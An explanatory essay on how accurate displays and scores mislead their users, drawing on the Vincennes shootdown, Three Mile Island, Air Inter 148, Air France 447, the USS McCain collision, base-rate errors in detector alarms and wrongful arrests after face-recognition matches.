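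Ding's choice of cases raises a similar difficulty. Besides the Aegis accident, he studies the later Patriot shootdowns and the collision of USS McCain. All three involved systems developed on the waterfall model, but he says this was the typical way to develop military software. If nine in ten military systems were developed this way and the process had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would still all involve waterfall systems about 73 per cent of the time. His one contrasting case is a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users. It coped well with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, but he admits that this was a single mission.

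His theory also partly incorporates rival theories, because he argues that poor development can make a system too complex or leave its operators unable to manage it. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

An experiment could distinguish between the three theories better than another case study. Researchers could replay the recorded flight to many trained crews in a simulator, giving half of them a climb indicator. If the design was mainly at fault, most crews without the indicator would make the error, but few with it would. If high reliability theory is right, errors would cluster in badly led crews, whichever display they had. If the normal-accidents view is right, errors would be rare unless the researchers also replayed the change of track number.

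### Command decisions and the ship's position

Several critics thought the display mattered much less than the captain's decisions, which they said had created the conditions in which misreading an altitude could be fatal. Carlson, who commanded the Sides, and the Newsweek investigation blamed Rogers's handling of his ship and its position in Iranian waters. *Machine Failing* also places the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters at the time, and cites accounts in which Rogers's aggressive pursuit of the gunboats added to the time pressure.

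Crowe disagreed, and argued that Iran had started the surface fight and bore the main responsibility. He accepted that Aegis loses much of its advantage close to an enemy airfield, where its long-range radar can no longer give the crew extra time, but he blamed this on geography rather than the system.

The Gulf's geography is a weak excuse, however, because the Navy chose to send the ship there. Crowe defended that choice by saying that an Aegis cruiser was the best protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. That may be correct, but it doesn't make Aegis, even when it performs as designed, suited to telling airliners from fighters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* contrasted the all-out conflict that Aegis radar was meant for with the half-peace of the Gulf. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly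 aircraft from hostile ones were meant mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate.

Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. It argued that the United States had shot the aircraft down recklessly and unlawfully after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on the argument. Crowe's verdict on Aegis would not have helped the American side much, because the mistake is harder to excuse if the correct altitude was available on board than if the radar had been faulty.

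Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley researcher who had studied operations aboard American aircraft carriers, called the claim that Aegis worked correctly perhaps the most misleading statement of all. He compared it to saying that an operation succeeded but the patient died. He considered the relevant system to be the whole ship, including its crew and organisation.

Rochlin distinguishes *management*, in which people act under uncertainty and revise their picture of the situation, from *control*, in which they fit incoming information into a model that supposedly covers the situation. On the carriers he observed, a tactical officer combined many sources into one picture. On the Vincennes, he argues, the computer-run missile system had become central, the tactical officer was another input to it, and the captain's main job was to decide whether to let it fire. The crew were ready to carry out a response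 but poorly prepared to ask what else the aircraft might be. The crew of the Sides, with simpler equipment, could try out other explanations.

Rochlin's argument about stress is convincing. Any warship should expect confusion and danger in combat, so a ship that can't function under them is a poor weapon, however good its electronics are. His comparison with the Sides is less convincing, since he concedes that its crew were under less pressure. Rogers's decision to hold his fire at 20 miles also looks more like what Rochlin calls management than what he calls control. And judging a system by one outcome is too strict, because any system that people use often enough will eventually produce a bad one.

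### Whether this was automation bias

The crew's handling of the altitude data was the opposite of what automation bias predicts. The air-warfare officer had the altitude from Aegis in front of him but believed his colleagues instead. Trusting a mistaken report is an ordinary error, and he could have made it on a ship without computers.

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 largely from a machine's output, a Mode II reply that appeared briefly in the first minutes and did not return. The ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner, only its Mode III code. Those who kept calling it an F-14 gave one early reading more weight than everything the equipment showed afterwards. This is closer to automation bias, although they also relied on intelligence warnings and each other's agreement.

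A single label for the whole accident would therefore mislead anyone planning a remedy. Training operators to be more sceptical of their instruments might have prevented the false identification, but would have made the altitude error worse. The crew needed to know what each reading referred to and when to look at it again.

### Responsibility after a verdict of "human error"

"Human error" accurately describes what happened at the consoles, but it leaves out the people who decided what the consoles would show. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official investigation and none to RCA. An expert on military accidents told him that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because the officers who staff them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. Rochlin blamed a Navy tradition of asking whether the captain acted reasonably on the information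 he had, when the more useful question was why that information was so wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, even though he had limited control over it.

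The press coverage of the Vincennes fits her description well, but the official consequences do not, because the explanation of "human error" cleared the machine while bringing the crew little punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Rogers and his weapons officer later received decorations, and Rochlin noted that the citations did not mention the airliner. Carlucci said that the crew's errors, even taken together, did not appear to change the picture decisively, and he and Crowe asserted that only Iran could have prevented the disaster, the Los Angeles Times reported.

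Operators still had a duty to check, and Elish's idea shouldn't be used to deny it. Crist thought that a quick look at the read-out would have shown the air-warfare officer that the altitude was increasing. This was slightly harder than he made it sound, because the read-out showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Between 15 and 10 miles, the airliner climbed from 11,000 to 12,950 feet. At 385 knots that took about 47 seconds, a climb of roughly 40 feet a second. Two readings five seconds apart would have differed by about 200 feet, and the officer would have had to remember one five-digit number and compare it with the next while people shouted around him.

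He could have done that, and the report he was about to pass on was important enough to justify the effort. The case against Rogers is weaker on this point, because he was fighting the gunboats and had put his most experienced air-warfare officer beside him so that someone else would watch the aircraft. Neither man had any say in whether the console showed that an aircraft was climbing, which the Navy and RCA had decided more than a decade earlier.

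## How have accurate displays misled users in other accidents?

The tapes from the Vincennes show what the consoles displayed, but not how the crew came to believe something else. In four other accidents, investigators linked the users' false belief, with varying confidence, to a particular light, number, sound or control. These accidents happened at a nuclear power station, on two airliners and on another American warship.

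### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure, as designed, but failed to close when the pressure dropped. Cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted. Senator Gary Hart told a U.S. congressional hearing that it was the most serious known accident of its kind in the world.

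The control room had a light for this valve. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications that it had not.

The difference between a command and a machine's state matters only when the machine fails to respond. Suppose the valve sticks open once in every 50 times it should close. The light looks the same all 50 times, so an operator who sees it should still allow a 2 per cent chance that the valve is open. The operator can reasonably assume that the valve has closed, but should not dismiss instruments that suggest a leak. Detecting the failure would require a light connected to a sensor on the valve itself.

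The Kemeny Commission found that the light was installed after an incident a year earlier, when the valve had also stuck open. The light was therefore a response to that failure, but it could not show whether the valve was stuck.

Other lights in the same control room did show whether valves were open or closed. Two correctly showed closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines, which supply water to carry heat away from the reactor, but an operator missed both. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves. Because they were used to such lights, they may have read the relief-valve light the same way, though this is a guess.

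It is unclear whether the operators misread the light or relied on it too much. If they misread it as showing the valve's position, a label such as "close signal sent" might have corrected them. But they would have learned nothing new from the label if they already knew that the light showed only the signal and assumed that the valve had responded.

Other investigations had concluded that the fundamental cause was "operator error". The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but did not think this explained why they acted as they did. It called their training deficient and counted the light among the sources of their confusion.

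### Air Inter 148: the same digits in two modes

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Twenty-two months later, the French transport ministry published the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

A mode is a setting that changes what a control or a figure means. On the A320's autopilot panel, pilots could set a descent as an angle in degrees or as a speed in feet per minute, depending on the mode. The same window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". Mode confusion is acting as though the system is in one mode when it is in another.

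The two settings lead to very different descents. An aircraft on a 3.3-degree path loses

6,076 × tan 3.3° ≈ 350 feet per nautical mile.

At 137 knots, a plausible approach speed, it covers about 2.28 nautical miles a minute, so it descends at

350 × 2.28 ≈ 800 feet a minute.

The Commission of Investigation gives this rate for the published approach. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. At the same forward speed, that would be a descent angle of more than 13 degrees.

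The crew had little time to notice. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by a German research group, puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. Two miles later, the aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, when it should have been at about 4,300 feet. At 3,300 feet a minute, a descent of 2,380 feet takes about 43 seconds.

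Nobody has proved that the pilots confused the modes, and Flight International reported only that the crew "may have" set the switch wrongly. The evidence is largely that 3.3 degrees would have given almost exactly the right descent, and the aircraft instead descended at a rate with the same digits. An unrelated mistake would rarely produce that match, but the Commission of Investigation also kept open the "very improbable" hypothesis that the panel had malfunctioned, because either the mode button was faulty or the value the pilot entered was corrupted. In that case a component failed, and the accident doesn't belong in this category.

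The Commission was more confident that the crew did not notice the abnormal descent that followed. Under every hypothesis it kept, the accident could not have happened otherwise. The nose was unusually low, the speed was increasing, and the vertical speed was plainly wrong. As on the Vincennes, the crew had correct information in front of them that contradicted what they believed.

The pilots also had other things to attend to. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, describes how they had planned to land on one runway but agreed to use another to avoid a delay. They then accepted a controller's offer of radar guidance to shorten the approach, and began descending while still about ten degrees left of the approach track. The Commission of Investigation noted that neither pilot had experience of new-generation aircraft before training on the A320, and that both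 were used to a crew of three.

The aircraft also had no ground-proximity alarm, which would not have depended on the autopilot's mode. French rules did not yet require one, and Flight International reports that Air Inter had chosen not to fit it because it produced many false alarms. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, though the airline made the choice for its pilots.

The Commission of Investigation made a preliminary recommendation about the autopilot display within a month of the crash. Its final report recommended that the panel show descent values unambiguously and that the main flight display repeat the selected value. Airbus later changed the interface. A court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the design.

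### Air France 447: a stall warning that fell silent

The loss of Air France Flight 447 began with an equipment failure that produced a false speed reading. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate speed. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, the speed on the left-hand display then fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

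The aircraft could have survived the false speed readings. BEA's simulation suggested that its altitude would have changed little if the copilot at the controls had done nothing. Instead, he raised the nose, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three displayed speeds were correct again. For roughly the next 40 seconds, the crew had correct speeds and a correct warning but still did not recognise the stall, which makes this period the accident's best example of users misunderstanding accurate output.

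The stall warning then stopped, although the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. It depended on sensors that need enough airflow to measure that angle, so to prevent false warnings, its designers had set it to switch off whenever all three speed readings were below 60 knots. That rule sounds sensible for an aircraft that is barely moving, but Flight 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds dropped below the limit.

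When the copilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. Anyone who thought silence meant safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

This reversal is an example of a system misleading people while working as designed, but it came late. The BEA thought that by then the crew could probably no longer have regained control. The intermittent warning may well have confused the captain, who returned to the cockpit from a rest seconds before it first stopped, but it can't explain why his colleagues had ignored 54 seconds of continuous warning.

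BEA inferred several possible explanations for that from the recordings. The warning had sounded twice, for about a second or less, just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made the pilots distrust it. The copilot at the controls also seems to have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. He said something to that effect and tried to extend the speed brakes.

An arrow on his display may have encouraged this belief. It showed the aircraft's predicted speed ten seconds ahead, based on recent changes in the measured speed. When the probe on his side thawed, the speed reading jumped back towards its true value, and for several seconds the arrow would have indicated acceleration. This gives some support to RCA managers' objection to a climb indicator for Aegis, because the arrow was also calculated from unreliable readings.

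The copilot may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars that guide a pilot towards a selected path. The bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed and came back when the readings seemed consistent. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their cruising altitude, but by the time the long stall warning began, they were showing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Only a separate line of text showed the change. BEA suggested that the copilot trusted the bars to keep him level, which would make this another case of mode confusion, although here a computer had changed the mode.

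The computers had rejected the speed readings, but the screen of failure messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and never the cause. The other copilot still worked out that they had "lost the speeds", but neither copilot applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

### How other crews handled the same failure

BEA's human-factors specialists asked whether a different crew would have reacted in the same way. This is close to the test of imagining someone else in the original user's place. BEA had some evidence from 13 other flights it examined, on which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising.

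| | The 13 other flights | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of false speed readings | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 61 seconds at most |
| Stall warning | On 9 flights | Yes |
| Applied the airspeed procedure | No crew, as far as the records show | No |
| Control of altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea |

The other crews understood the failure only slightly better. Four of the 13 crews did not realise their speed readings were unreliable, and BEA found that crews tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The crews survived mainly because they kept the aircraft roughly level or descended. On five flights the crew deliberately descended after a stall warning, so at least some pilots responded in the right direction.

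Pilots' experience also gave them reason to discount the stall warning, even though it worked as designed. At cruising altitude, a gust can briefly push the angle of attack past the warning threshold, and BEA accepted that such warnings did not mean the flight was in danger as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed normal. On Flight 447, the warning lasted for 54 seconds and the wing was actually stalling.

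BEA concluded that other crews could easily have failed to react to the first, brief warnings. The comparison with other crews supports that conclusion but is much weaker evidence about the long warning, because no other crew in the group had flown into a sustained stall. In an earlier incident on a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots raised the nose after the probes iced over but pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded. The plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

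In 2023, a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both in May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies planned to appeal, according to RTTNews' *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

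### USS John S. McCain: steering that had moved

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. Sailors controlled the destroyer's steering and engines from touch screens on the bridge, and could transfer control of either from one console to another.

At 5:19 a.m., the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he decided that the helmsman would keep steering while a second sailor, the lee helmsman, took over the throttles. But during the change someone unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helmsman's console as well. The helmsman found that his controls no longer worked and believed the ship had lost steering.

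The destroyer John S McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), a report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The NTSB found that steering control had been available at all times. The helmsman's observation at his console was real, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it.

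The transfer was possible because the steering system was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The mode mattered here too, but it changed what the controls allowed rather than what a number meant.

The belief that steering had failed led to further errors. When the crew tried to slow the ship, the lee helmsman reduced only the port throttle, and the imbalance turned the ship faster towards the tanker. Nobody on the bridge was watching how he carried out his orders, according to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern then mistakenly turned the rudder to port for a short time, which delayed the attempt to turn away. The Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reported the NTSB's conclusion that the watch could have prevented the collision until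 about 30 seconds before it happened.

Better knowledge of the consoles would probably have helped, but the Navy had not made sure its sailors had it. According to The Maritime Executive, the Navy itself found that the senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles. The NTSB named the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also faulted the bridge team for not following the emergency procedure for lost steering, which required them to warn nearby ships.

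The design was also partly to blame. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB's view that the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". In 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to mechanical controls on its destroyers. An officer glancing at two levers side by side could at least see that one was further forward than the other. By then the captain had pleaded guilty to negligence, so he publicly bore more of the blame than Captain Rogers had.

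### Comparison with the Vincennes

| Accident | What the equipment indicated or did | What the users apparently believed | How well it fits the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The controls had signalled the valve to close | The valve was closed | Well for the light, although the valve itself had failed |
| Air Inter 148 | A descent of 3,300 feet a minute | Probably a descent of 3.3 degrees | Well, if the pilots did confuse the modes |
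| Air France 447 | A true stall warning, which later stopped at low measured speeds | Possibly that the warning was false or the aircraft too fast | Partly, because false speed readings came first |
| USS John S. McCain | Steering had moved to another console | Steering had failed | Fairly well for the steering, less well for the throttles |

The Air Inter crash most resembles Captain Rogers's track-number theory. In both, someone could read the digits correctly but misunderstand what they referred to. In the McCain accident, steering control moved to another console without the helmsman noticing, much as track number 4474 passed to another aircraft without an alert.

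Three Mile Island differs from the Vincennes case in whether the display contained the information the operator needed. The Aegis read-out showed the right altitude, so an operator could have corrected his mistake by checking it again. Operators at Three Mile Island could not have learned from the light that the valve was open, however long they looked at it.

Flight 447 offers some support for scenario fulfilment, since the copilot, fearing excessive speed, may have taken the noise and vibration of a stall as signs of it. But the false readings, the arrow and the flight director also gave him reasons for confusion unrelated to his expectations. He died in the crash, so he could not explain which of them he had believed.

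### What accident reports leave out

An accident report can show that a misunderstanding happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Suppose pilots misread one autopilot panel once in 1,000 approaches and another once in a million. Each panel might have contributed to one fatal crash, and the two reports could be much the same. To compare the panels, investigators would also need to know how many approaches ended safely, and in how many of those a pilot chose the wrong mode and then corrected it.

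Ordinary use can completely hide a user's misunderstanding of a display. Any operator at Three Mile Island who thought the light showed the valve's position would have been right about the position every time the valve closed normally. Nobody would have noticed a mistake, and the operator would have become more confident in the misunderstanding.

BEA's 13 flights are the only comparison group in these four cases, and the group is small. Even if one in five such failures ended in a crash, 13 in a row would end safely about 5 per cent of the time. The flights were also not a random sample, because BEA could study only those with crew reports and recorded data, which several other known events lacked.

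Investigators also already know the outcome when they look for whatever might have contributed to a disaster, and a confusing display is easy to find once someone has died after misunderstanding it. They usually recommend changes to training, procedures and equipment together, so even a long period without another accident would not show whether changing the display was the reason.

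## What goes wrong when the output is a score, a match or a probability?

The operators in the earlier accidents mostly misunderstood displays of something physical, such as an altitude or a signal to a valve. Many newer systems produce a score, a match or a probability instead. Such an output can be accurate and still mislead, because users take it as the answer to a different question. For example, a face-recognition score of 93 per cent measures how similar a computer calculates two photographs to be. It does not measure how likely they are to show the same person, which is what a detective wants to know.

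### A detector that is 95 per cent accurate

Suppose 10,000 aircraft fly past a warship and 100 of them are hostile. A detector flags 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* writes it as

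P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here H is the hypothesis that an aircraft is hostile and D is the alarm. P(H) is the base rate, 1 per cent. P(D|H) is the chance of an alarm if the aircraft is hostile, and P(D) is the chance of an alarm from any aircraft, hostile or not. The operator wants P(H|D), the chance that an aircraft is hostile given an alarm:

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

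The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 aircraft correctly. An operator who concludes that each alarm is 95 per cent certain to be right has confused the probability that a hostile aircraft sets off an alarm, P(D|H), with the probability that an aircraft that sets off an alarm is hostile, P(H|D). For this detector, the two are equal only when half the aircraft are hostile. An alarm from the same equipment is therefore much less likely to be right beside a civil air corridor, where few aircraft are hostile, than in the middle of an air battle.

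The alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 1 per cent to 16 per cent. That may justify radioing the aircraft, but hardly firing a missile at it. If a second, equally good detector also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance would rise to about 78 per cent.

### How doctors and others read such figures

Psychologists have mostly studied this confusion with medical tests. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* sets out a standard problem in which 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. A screening test is positive for 80 of them and also for 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive result has the disease is therefore 80 in 1,030, or about 7.8 per cent.

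Doctors often get this wrong. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, describes a study in which he and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a problem of this kind, with the figures as percentages. Only 21 per cent found the right answer. After the researchers trained them to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, 87 per cent did.

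Natural frequencies are counts that reflect the base rate, such as "80 of the 1,030 women who tested positive". Someone who reads percentages has to multiply each one by the base rate before comparing them, but with the counts, that multiplication is already done. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced the idea in 1995, and many experiments have since confirmed that it helps.

Natural frequencies help less on average than the result with gynaecologists suggests. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 4 per cent of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and 24 per cent when they saw natural frequencies, so about three quarters still failed. In their own experiment, Weber and his colleagues found that many participants converted the counts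 back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation.

The difference between 87 and 24 per cent probably comes from the training. The gynaecologists had learned a method, whereas the meta-analysis measured the effect of only presenting the problem in a different form. A designer who rewords an alarm without training anyone should expect a result closer to 24 per cent.

Users may not notice that they have misunderstood. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly when they were presented as percentages, compared with almost 30 per cent of participants when they were presented as natural frequencies. Yet participants rated the two versions about equally useful. Asking users whether an output is helpful is therefore a poor test of whether they understand it.

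Some of the research is closer to military work. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, extended the effect to problems with several pieces of evidence or more than two hypotheses, closer to what a radar operator faces. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, mentions one in which brief training with natural frequencies made intelligence analysts' estimates more coherent. Coherent estimates obey the rules of probability, but they can still be wrong. In another study in the collection, business students gained more from the format than experienced managers did.

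All of this evidence is limited because the problems supply the base rate, which users outside the laboratory often don't know. A detective can't restate a face-recognition result as "so many out of so many" unless somebody has counted how often such results are right.

### What a face-recognition search returns

Police usually start with a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of stored photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system returns the highest-scoring faces as a list of candidates.

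A list of several people contains at most one correct identification. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) points out that if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. The software has not malfunctioned in that case, because its task was to find similar faces. (The ACLU, or American Civil Liberties Union, campaigns against police use of facial recognition and represents several people whom police wrongly arrested.)

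False matches also become more common as the database grows. If each comparison with a stranger's photograph has a chance *f* of passing the system's threshold, a search of *N* photographs will produce on average *N* × *f* false matches. The table assumes that *f* is one in a million and that the comparisons are independent. This rate is only illustrative, as the real one depends on the algorithm, the threshold and the image quality.

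| Photographs searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | almost 100% |

The last row uses the 2022 size of FACES, a Florida police database that contains mugshots and driver's licence photographs. Even if the culprit were certain to be in it and to pass the threshold, he would be only one of about 40 matches. With a good photograph he would probably be near the top of the list, so the first candidate deserves more suspicion than that fraction implies. But if he is not in the database, the first candidate will be someone else.

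Police want large databases because the culprit is more likely to be in them, but large databases also contain closer lookalikes. The most similar stranger among 38.5 million photographs will usually resemble the culprit more than the most similar stranger among 10,000, and so will be harder for a witness or an officer to rule out.

When software selects a candidate for his resemblance to the culprit, it weakens the check that police most often rely on, a photo lineup. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a candidate is guilty, and that witnesses pick a real culprit out of six photographs 80 per cent of the time. If an innocent candidate looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, a guessing witness will pick him about one time in six. Being picked then raises the chance of his guilt to about 55 per cent. But if software selected him for his resemblance,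 witnesses might pick him 60 per cent of the time, and being picked raises the chance of his guilt to only 25 per cent. The witness appears to confirm the software's result but is largely responding to the same resemblance.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face-recognition match, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. White (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, that software had wrongly linked his driver's licence photograph to a shoplifting suspect. Police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup, and a witness picked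 it. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by omitting information from the warrant application, and that Detroit had no face-recognition policy at the time.

The city settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 without admitting liability and accepted new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a lineup. They need independent evidence even to hold the lineup. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. Police may run a face-recognition search only when investigating certain violent crimes or first-degree home invasion, so they could not run one in a shoplifting case like the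 one that led to Williams's arrest.

Each lead must also come with a written warning that the result is always false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. Examiners must disclose how many other photographs of the candidate the database contained. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that this includes photographs the search did not return as leads. If the software matched only one of six photographs of a man in the database, investigators would have a reason to doubt the match, but they couldn't know that from a single name and score.

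The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that had followed face-recognition leads between 2017 and 2023. Where police had no independent evidence, they had to notify the prosecutor.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

The problem went well beyond Detroit. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face-recognition matches, with no other evidence, according to Fortune (2025). It counted at least eight wrongful arrests.

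By spring 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU had listed 14 wrongful arrests, and ACLU of Florida counted 15 that June. Neither list includes Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024, or Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case is described below. Adding them gives at least 17. Some of the arrests are old, so the rising total doesn't show that police are making the mistake more often. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021 and spent six months in jail, but her case became public only in 2026.

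Robert Dillon's case is unusually well documented, although most of the details are allegations in his lawsuit. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and the images showed a shadowed face turned away from the camera. A sergeant at another agency ran a search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features."

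The restaurant manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The investigator also asked for licence-plate records, which showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. According to the ACLU of Florida, the investigator did not tell the judge about those records, the distance or Dillon's denial. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. More than two months later, prosecutors dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer showed that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

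Osorio's case has produced the clearest legal ruling. In August 2024, a man tried to cash an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that software linked a detective's image of the man to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case that May because he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the cheque.

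In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio still has to prove his allegations.

Many of these people had an unusually good defence because they lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. Dillon, Osorio and Kimberlee Williams all did, and so did Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. An innocent person who lived near the crime and was at home alone that evening would find it much harder to prove a mistake. There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones, though nobody knows how many. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and the known cases, like the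 accident reports, can't show how common the error is.

### Poor matching and misused candidates

Two faults can lead to these arrests. The software may match poorly and return someone whom a better algorithm or photograph would have excluded. Or it may return a genuine lookalike, and police wrongly treat him as identified rather than as a candidate.

Osorio's case shows signs of poor matching. Judging by the images in the court file, he and the suspect were both black men with facial hair but differed in head shape, features and complexion. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Lipps also claims in her lawsuit that she did not look like the suspect. In Dillon's case, the poor photograph may have been more to blame than the algorithm.

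Matching accuracy also varies between groups. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, had found most algorithms more likely to misidentify people of colour, women and the elderly, although the differences were very small for the most accurate algorithms. By then, prosecutors had fully cleared seven people whom US police had arrested on false matches, and six of the seven were black.

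The arrest of Trevis Williams in New York in 2025 looks more like misuse. Police arrested him even though they could see that he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. That difference doesn't show that the software matched badly, because it compares faces and doesn't measure height.

In 2023, a Reno casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, reportedly with 100 per cent certainty. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. The officer who arrested him suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the licensing department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened.

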